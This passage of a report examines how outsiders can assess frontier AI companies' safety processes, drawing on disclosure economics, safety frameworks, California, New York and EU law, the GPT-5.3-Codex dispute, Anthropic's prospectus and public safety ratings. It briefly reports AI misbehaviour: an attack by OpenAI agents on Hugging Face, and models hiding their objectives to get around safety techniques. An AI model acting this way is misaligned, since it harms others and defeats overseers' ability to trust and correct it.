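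This example has a second stable outcome. If customers assume that only the worst company would stay silent, they pay a silent company 30. The middle company then prefers to disclose and keep 40, so the customers' assumption is correct. Bertomeu and colleagues' rule for choosing between such outcomes picks the one in which silent companies receive the highest price, here 45. Still, the second outcome suggests that a strong expectation of disclosure can sustain itself when disclosure costs are moderate. At a cost above 30, the middle company would stay silent whatever customers assumed.

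In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, disclosure is free, but some companies have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. For example, suppose three of twelve companies have never tested their safety processes, and the other nine know that they are worth 90, 60 or 30, with three at each value. The companies at 90 and 60 disclose. The three at 30 stay silent, as do the three untested companies, which are worth 60 on average. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average of 45 for any silent company, and a company worth 30 gains 15 by not disclosing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling, in which silence looks so bad that every company discloses, has failed in several later models for the same reason.

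If disclosure also costs 20, the companies at 60 stay silent too. Silence is then worth 50, and suspicious customers can no longer make the middle companies disclose.

These models fit AI companies better in some cases than in others. Grossman assumed that sellers do not lie and that buyers can later check every statement for free. Outsiders can rerun some tests on a released model, but they cannot check a claim that an advisory body considered the risks carefully. Some disclosures would also harm a company much more than others. Explaining how M's filters work could do its developer considerable harm, while revealing whether the advisers agreed with the release would do little beyond causing embarrassment and some loss of candour. An outsider should therefore be more suspicious of silence about the advisers than of silence about the filters.

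Outsiders can learn more from a company's silence when its rules require written records. If a safety framework requires a written report before release, the report should exist, and failing to publish even a summary is informative. If a company makes a decision in conversation, it may have nothing to disclose.

The assumption that buyers reward safety is probably the least realistic. Many customers care mainly about what a model can do, and the victims of an attack carried out with a model might never have bought anything from its developer. Good and bad news are also hard to separate. An announcement that a model may have critical cyber capabilities is both a warning and an advertisement for the model's power.

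Evidence from other industries suggests that outsiders should be cautious about interpreting a company's silence. Bertomeu and colleagues studied company earnings forecasts and found that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which simpler models of disclosure rule out. They attribute this to disclosure costs that differ between companies and that outsiders can't observe. A silent AI company could therefore have a bad safety process, or a decent one that is unusually costly to reveal.

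### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

Compulsory disclosure may discourage a company from looking for risks, since it would have to publish whatever it found. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines this problem in a formal model.

Suppose that each of the twelve companies can choose whether to pay for tests, and that disclosure is free and voluntary. An untested company stays silent and gets 45. A tested company gets 90 or 60 if it discloses good results, and 45 if it stays silent about bad ones, for an average of 65. Testing is therefore worth 20, and companies that can do it for less will test. Now suppose that the law requires tested companies to publish their results. Silence then means only that a company has not tested, so customers pay it the average of 60. A tested company gets 90, 60 or 30, which also averages 60.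 Testing no longer earns anything, so no company tests and customers learn nothing.

The effect is less extreme in Polinsky and Shavell's full model, where companies still gain something from testing because knowing the risk helps them set a better price. Polinsky and Shavell find that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, since compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have but voluntary disclosure leads them to collect more.

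Publishing only how much a company has tested could backfire in a similar way. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when outsiders can see how much evidence a company gathers, the company can commit to gathering less. Under the voluntary rule, companies test partly to avoid the suspicion that silence brings. In the example, an untested company that could prove it had not tested would get 60 rather than 45, so it would have less reason to test.

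According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye showed in 2017 that higher damages for failing to disclose can lead to less disclosure. One explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. In a later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, managers also lose reputation if they hide bad news. They disclose good news and the very worst news, and hide everything in between.

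A government could require companies to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly regulate what companies investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. But regulators rarely know enough to choose the right tests. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and did not require them to test how long brake cables last. A fixed list of tests for AI models would probably have worse gaps, because the models change so fast. Safety frameworks fill some of these gaps by committing companies to look for particular dangers, but the companies write the frameworks themselves.

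Another answer is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Customers then know they will be compensated, so in Polinsky and Shavell's model it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. The original worry remains if a company pays only when it was negligent. Strict liability would be less reliable for the largest AI risks, since a company could not pay for a catastrophe and victims might not be able to prove which model was involved.

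Companies can also test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose what they know is desirable. In the example above, testing changes the prices but makes no company safer, so society loses nothing if it stops. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are more valuable because a company that finds a problem can fix it or delay the release.

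Companies have reasons of their own to test too. A developer that lets M write code for its internal systems needs to know whether M will damage them, and it can't sell M's abilities without measuring them. Companies would still have these reasons if they had to disclose their decisions, but the reasons are weaker for rare harms to strangers. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of papers from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, which they blame on commercial incentives. But the figure for leading universities was only 6%, so lack of interest may explain much of the shortage, and the companies may have done research they did not publish.

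Outside assessors can reduce the problem by running tests that a company would rather avoid. But if the company decides whether they return, it may not invite them back after a harsh report. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research considered this when writing about the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A legal duty to admit assessors would ease that pressure, because a company could not avoid the next review by withholding an invitation.

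## What do companies publish about their safety process, and what does the law require?

Frontier AI developers publish some safety documents by choice and others because the law requires it. A company that breaks a voluntary promise usually risks only its reputation, while one that breaks a legal duty can be fined.

### How to read the documents

A safety framework describes the process in advance, and a system card reports the results for a model, but neither usually describes how the process was carried out. A system card may give a model's score on a test of hacking skill but leave out how long the testers had, which tests they dropped, and what score would have stopped the release. Anthropic's list of what its system cards contain, published on its Transparency Hub (a web page about its commitments), includes capabilities, limitations, safety results and training information, but not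 who approved the release.

Risk reports come closer, because part of each one covers what the company has already done. Anthropic commits to reporting any goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects it hopes to complete, that it missed. If it deployed certain powerful models internally between reports, it must discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable. It also promises to mark every redaction in the public version and to try to explain each one briefly.

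Commitments in the same policy can differ in how firmly they are worded. In its policy, Anthropic says it "will" publish risk reports on a schedule, will "aim to" minimise redactions, and will "work toward" a practice of outside review. An outsider could easily show that the company had broken the first commitment, but would struggle to show that it had broken either of the others.

A deadline also depends on the event it is counted from. Anthropic promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Suppose staff start using M, the imaginary model of earlier sections, on March 1 and determine on May 15 that it poses such risks. The analysis is due on June 14, 105 days after they first used the model. If the assessment had taken until August, the deadline would have been later too, and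 outsiders could not have known.

A company's summary of its safety policy can make the policy sound stricter than it is. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that its risk reports are subject to review by independent outsiders. The policy itself requires a review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report both covers a model that can automate the company's AI research and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

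Readers also need to know which document covers their question. Anthropic treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, to comply with California's law. The scaling policy's thresholds currently cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, so someone who wants to know what Anthropic has promised about cyberattacks should start with the compliance framework.

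### What a new version reveals

Companies seldom announce that they have become less strict, but they do publish new versions of their policies. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, and its April 2025 framework no longer did. To find such changes, a reader can take each promise in the old version and check whether the new version keeps the same trigger, required action and exceptions. A change log helps, but it is the company's own account of what changed, so the two texts are better evidence.

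Comparing versions of a company's safety policy can reveal how its commitments have changed. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. The current policy still promises a delay when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. It also includes commitments meant to hold Anthropic to the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them. In other cases, the company promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

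In the introduction to its new policy, Anthropic explains why it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The old policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. But Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

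This argument is serious because a pause by one company could achieve little. However, any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody stops. A pledge to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep. If a company withdraws the pledge before that point, outsiders have reason to doubt its other promises that would be hard to keep. Still, withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it in private.

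The new version gave outsiders more information but limited the company's conduct less. It introduced risk reports and the roadmap, and it committed Anthropic to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models are as dangerous. But compliance is harder to check, because it used to depend on whether Anthropic had kept going without the required safeguards and now may depend on what executives believed about their rivals.

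Outsiders can't tell from comparing the texts who proposed the change or whether a particular model prompted it, and they can't predict everything the company will do. For example, Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which the policy did not obviously require, and Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

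### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose this risk. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

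| Law or code | What the company publishes | What only an authority receives | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework; a transparency report on each new frontier model, with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Transparency report: by release. Changes to the framework: within 30 days. Summaries: every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
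| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same, plus a statement of who owns the developer | Incidents: 72 hours. Otherwise close to California's deadlines | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold; technical documentation, on request; reports of serious incidents | Notice: two weeks. Incidents: without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
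| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework; a full report on each model | Model report: normally by release. Incidents: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, but does not itself set a safety standard. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not require the company to explain how it reached any particular decision.

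This approach spares legislators from guessing which tests will suit next year's models, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer can break the law by missing the date it promised for a particular safeguard, but probably not if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Keeping it could help an investigation, because the company can't claim that it no longer has the redacted passage.

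Of the legal requirements, the confidential summaries address internal use most directly. If M's developer assesses whether M could escape human oversight while writing the company's code, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment, though not the evidence behind it, even if the company never sells M. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. This addresses most objections about trade secrets and security, but it also means the public can't tell whether the summaries are any good or whether the office has the expertise to question them.

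European authorities can demand much more. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request documentation and run its own evaluations, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. But the Act applies mainly once a company places a model on the European market. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An AI company could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only for research. Signing the Code is also voluntary. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

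The penalties differ greatly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes, while three per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A Californian violation could still hurt a company's reputation, and a series of violations would cost more, but the fine alone would not deter a company with a valuable model to launch.

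Each state law either protects whistleblowers or leaves existing protections in place. Neither requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

### Checking a promise: GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said this was a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required.

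The complaint can be checked against the April 2025 version of the framework, which was in force at the time. For models with High cyber capability, it called for protection against misuse by customers. It also called for safeguards against misalignment (here, the danger that the model itself would deceive its users or sabotage their work) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that the misalignment requirement applied as soon as OpenAI treated the model as High.

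OpenAI mainly argued that the requirement did not apply. It said in the system card that these safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy evaluations (indirect tests) and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The spokesperson also said OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

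The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could establish this, because the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and one of its earlier, less capable models had already done very well on measures of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The public record settles part of the dispute by showing that OpenAI treated the model as High, that the framework linked High cyber capability to safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI explained its narrower reading in a document it published with the model, not in an earlier amendment to the framework. On the wording alone, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage. But a company should write a condition into its rule before relying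 on it.

Outsiders cannot tell from the record whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because that depends on test results and expert judgement they could not fully examine. They also cannot tell when OpenAI adopted its interpretation. OpenAI's account is much more convincing if the Safety Advisory Group recorded this reading months before the launch than if someone thought of it that week. The group's minutes would probably show when it was adopted.

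It is not clear whether OpenAI broke the law. If SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its Preparedness Framework, the law's good-faith exception might excuse an inaccurate statement about compliance that came from an honest misreading, but it does not obviously excuse a failure to comply. Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce this part of the law. After the complaint, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

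### When a model card comes late

Outsiders can check when a company publishes a safety document more easily than they can check its safeguards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, in April. Critics said the first version of the card lacked detail. Google had described the release as experimental, but the public could already use the model. In August, a group of British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international commitments on transparency.

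Google has since changed its practice. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A gap may remain, because sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law. A company could try to call an early public release an evaluation, though the argument would be weak if millions of people were using the model for ordinary work.

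### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A company that drops a promise because its rivals might not match it has good reason to want a law that binds them all. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the largest developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those three subjects make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

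Under the draft, as Baker Botts explains, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. SB 53 uses similar figures, but to help define the risks that companies must assess and disclose. Under the draft, only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend it.

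In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety, and that a weak law now could prevent a stronger one later.

Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and defended it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". A single national rule would also spare developers from having to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. But Congress could achieve that by adopting the 72-hour deadline, without weakening any other requirement.

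After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 20, 2026). On November 30, Amodei published an outline of legislation that differs from the leaked draft on the main point for disclosure. According to InfoCom, he now wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the new rules. He also wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). These proposals fit Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge much better than the October draft did. Their effect on state laws will depend on the exact wording of a bill, which the outline does not provide.

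Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI rules by the end of November. The leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, which would require someone to decide which laws qualify. New York's shorter deadline for incident reports seems more protective than California's, but it's harder to compare a law that requires more publication with one that gives a regulator more confidential information.

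### What share prospectuses add

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a prospectus. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so a false statement there carries more legal risk than one in a blog post about safety. Anthropic made its prospectus public on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19.

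The most useful information for outsiders is about who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company formed by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors not chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people Anthropic affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

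NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's trust appoints four of the seven directors, but that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute, for example over whether to delay a model for further tests. Many employees now own valuable shares, so their financial interests could favour a launch. Anthropic had said on its Transparency Hub that the trust helps insulate its mission from commercial and shareholder pressure. The trust may provide that insulation from ordinary investors, but it has much less protection from the founders.

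The prospectus also lists more than 90 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledges that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. These warnings give reason to doubt the evidence that would reach the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, even if everyone followed the procedure.

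Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning is not always an admission that something has gone wrong. Words such as "may" and "could" often leave it unclear whether a problem has already happened, but the law limits this ambiguity. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had presented a security failure as only a possibility when it already knew of one.

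Commentators disagree about how frank the document is. News reports stressed its warnings about catastrophe, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The six-week delay Anthropic announced a month later suggests this conclusion was at least partly wrong. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days between finishing an advanced model and using it for research on later ones, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

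OpenAI has not given outsiders a comparable document. It announced in June that it had confidentially filed for a share offering, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported. It appears not to have published a prospectus by the start of December 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission can read a confidential filing and ask for changes, but investors and the public cannot see it yet. If OpenAI goes ahead, it must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting the shares to investors.

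## What do public ratings of AI companies measure?

Ratings let outsiders compare AI companies without reading every safety framework and system card. Three prominent ratings score different things, so a company can do well in one and badly in another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' overall safety practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores what each company discloses about one main model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, rates only the text of safety frameworks.

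| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index | SaferAI's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Indicators | 37, in six domains | 100 | 65, in four dimensions |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey, up to June 3, 2026 | A transparency report on each company's model | The frameworks alone |
| Who grades | Seven outside experts | Researchers from Stanford and three other universities | Four researchers |
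| Results | 2.66 (C+) to 0.33 (F), where an A+ is 4.3 | 95 to 14 out of 100, with an average of 40 | 34% to 8%, with a median of 18% |

### How the raters reach their scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates AI companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator, and reviewers then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score. In July 2026, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five companies scored below 0.9. No company scored above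 a D+ for existential safety.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they were split between a B and a D. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, had disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its own rules in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. That is not a financial conflict, but OpenAI might reasonably want to know how Revanur graded the company.

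The transparency index gives one point for each disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The index's researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* reports that IBM scored highest, with 95, partly because it disclosed enough for outside researchers to recreate its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

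The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 40. Some of the fall may be due to stricter criteria, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this and said that they had already finalised the scores and that a colleague had reviewed his work.

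SaferAI rates companies' frameworks against 65 criteria that it derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each criterion from 0% (the framework does not mention it) to 100%, and gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which came third with 24%, behind those of Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). SaferAI disclosed its role and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was too generous to G42.

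### OpenAI's 75% and 10%

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a framework explicitly describes the company's governance bodies and how they interact, with extra credit for a separate section on governance. OpenAI's framework has such a section. In it, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for "providing recommendations on potential next steps", and the board's Safety and Security Committee "can review decisions". SaferAI gave OpenAI 75% on this criterion, the mark for covering it in substantial detail with minor gaps.

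Another criterion covers what the company will share with its peers and with governments, and exactly who will receive it. OpenAI got 10% because its framework only mentions working with such bodies. Anthropic got 90% because it promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its baseline protections, and named organisations with which it would share worrying results about weapons.

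Neither score affects OpenAI's total much, because each criterion counts for about 0.4% of it. Each is a third of the transparency category, which is 5% of the governance dimension, which is a quarter of the total. If OpenAI rewrote its framework and got 90% for information sharing, its total would rise by a third of a percentage point.

Readers can't tell from the 75% whether the Safety Advisory Group met before a particular launch, whether the chief executive took its advice, or whether the group has much power. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% on a separate criterion for having such a committee, while the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the committee. Both judgements are fair, because SaferAI assessed whether the committee exists and the institute assessed whether it is strong enough.

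The 10% score is just as limited, because SaferAI graded only the commitments in the framework. OpenAI's cooperation with METR and the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires could not raise it.

### Do ratings reward disclosure rather than conduct?

The transparency index rewards disclosure by design, so a company that published a full and honest account of a reckless process should score well. The objection that ratings reward disclosure is more serious for the other two, because readers are likely to treat them as measures of safety.

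SaferAI accepts much of this criticism. It warns that a company may score too low if it has good practices but sparse documents, or too high if it makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. It gave xAI 75% for committing to tell the public about its models' risks, but noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results. xAI published a card about six weeks later. SaferAI replies that companies should document these practices publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

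That reply works better for low scores than for high ones. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted its peers' best provision on each criterion. SaferAI takes this as evidence that stronger commitments are feasible. But a company could reach 54% by copying other companies' text and changing nothing else. Companies outside the frontier hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and SaferAI suggests this may be partly because they face less pressure to carry out what they write.

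A company's score can also fall while its conduct stays the same. When Google DeepMind replaced the names of its three councils with an "appropriate governance function" in the next version of its framework, SaferAI lowered the company's score. The councils may well have kept meeting. The lower score is still a reasonable measure of what outsiders can check, since they no longer know which body to ask about.

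The Future of Life Institute tries harder to measure conduct. Its grades for current harms use results from outside safety benchmarks and each company's record of serious incidents. It also has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The institute found Meta's policy reasonable but judged that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A rating based only on the policy would not have reflected this.

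Even so, the institute relies mostly on public information and has to assume that official reports are true, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. The rating institute also admits that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor transparency from one with poor safety. For example, it does not grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

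### What the survey adds

To fill some of these gaps, the Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a survey of 35 questions in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies and only three about internal deployment. The institute also asked about financial and other ties between companies and their outside evaluators, which are hard to find in public documents. The answers give reviewers more information, but it still comes from the companies themselves.

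The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, as economic models of disclosure predict. But answering also helps directly, because completing the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer gave all ten equal weight, answering could raise a company's overall score by up to 0.07 of a point. Z.ai answered and Alibaba Cloud didn't, and Z.ai finished 0.01 of a point ahead.

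Not answering the survey may have hurt xAI's rating too. The company answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which is a weaker claim than saying that xAI has no such team. Reviewers can fairly mark down a company that declines to answer, but the grade is not a finding about what happens inside the company.

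### Whose weights?

Every overall score depends on someone's view of what matters most. Even giving one point per disclosure reflects such a view, because it makes a fact about training data count as much as a fact about risk. SaferAI set its own weights within each of its four dimensions and gave each dimension a quarter of the total. The order of its top two companies depends on that equal split. OpenAI leads on risk identification and risk analysis, while Anthropic leads on risk treatment and governance. If SaferAI moved ten percentage points of weight from governance to risk analysis, OpenAI would lead overall by about one point.

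The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator matters within a domain. It argues that this lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, but concedes that it makes the grades less consistent. SaferAI uses fixed weights, so anyone who disagrees with them can recalculate the result. However, the order of the institute's top three companies hardly depends on how it weights the six domains. Anthropic leads in five and gets the same letter grade as OpenAI in the sixth, and OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind in all six.

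The institute also uses judgement in choosing the indicators. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company with an excellent safety process could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The indicators also change between editions. In 2026, the institute added one on safety incidents and one on military use of AI. OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, and the new indicators may be part of the reason.

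### Where the rankings disagree

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear in all three ratings. xAI scores poorly in all three, with an F, 14 out of 100, and 16%. IBM, the most transparent company in the Stanford index, does not appear in the other two. The table compares the two ratings that deal most directly with safety.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, governance | SaferAI, governance |
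|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% | F | 16% |

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

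The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead by a point. Most of this difference comes from what they count. The institute's grades for the two companies' frameworks are only one step apart, and Google DeepMind owes most of its lead to the other domains, especially current harms and information sharing. SaferAI says it preferred Meta's framework because it was more explicit about how a model could cause a catastrophe and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". SaferAI's study did not cover safety research or model cards, which count in Google DeepMind's favour elsewhere.

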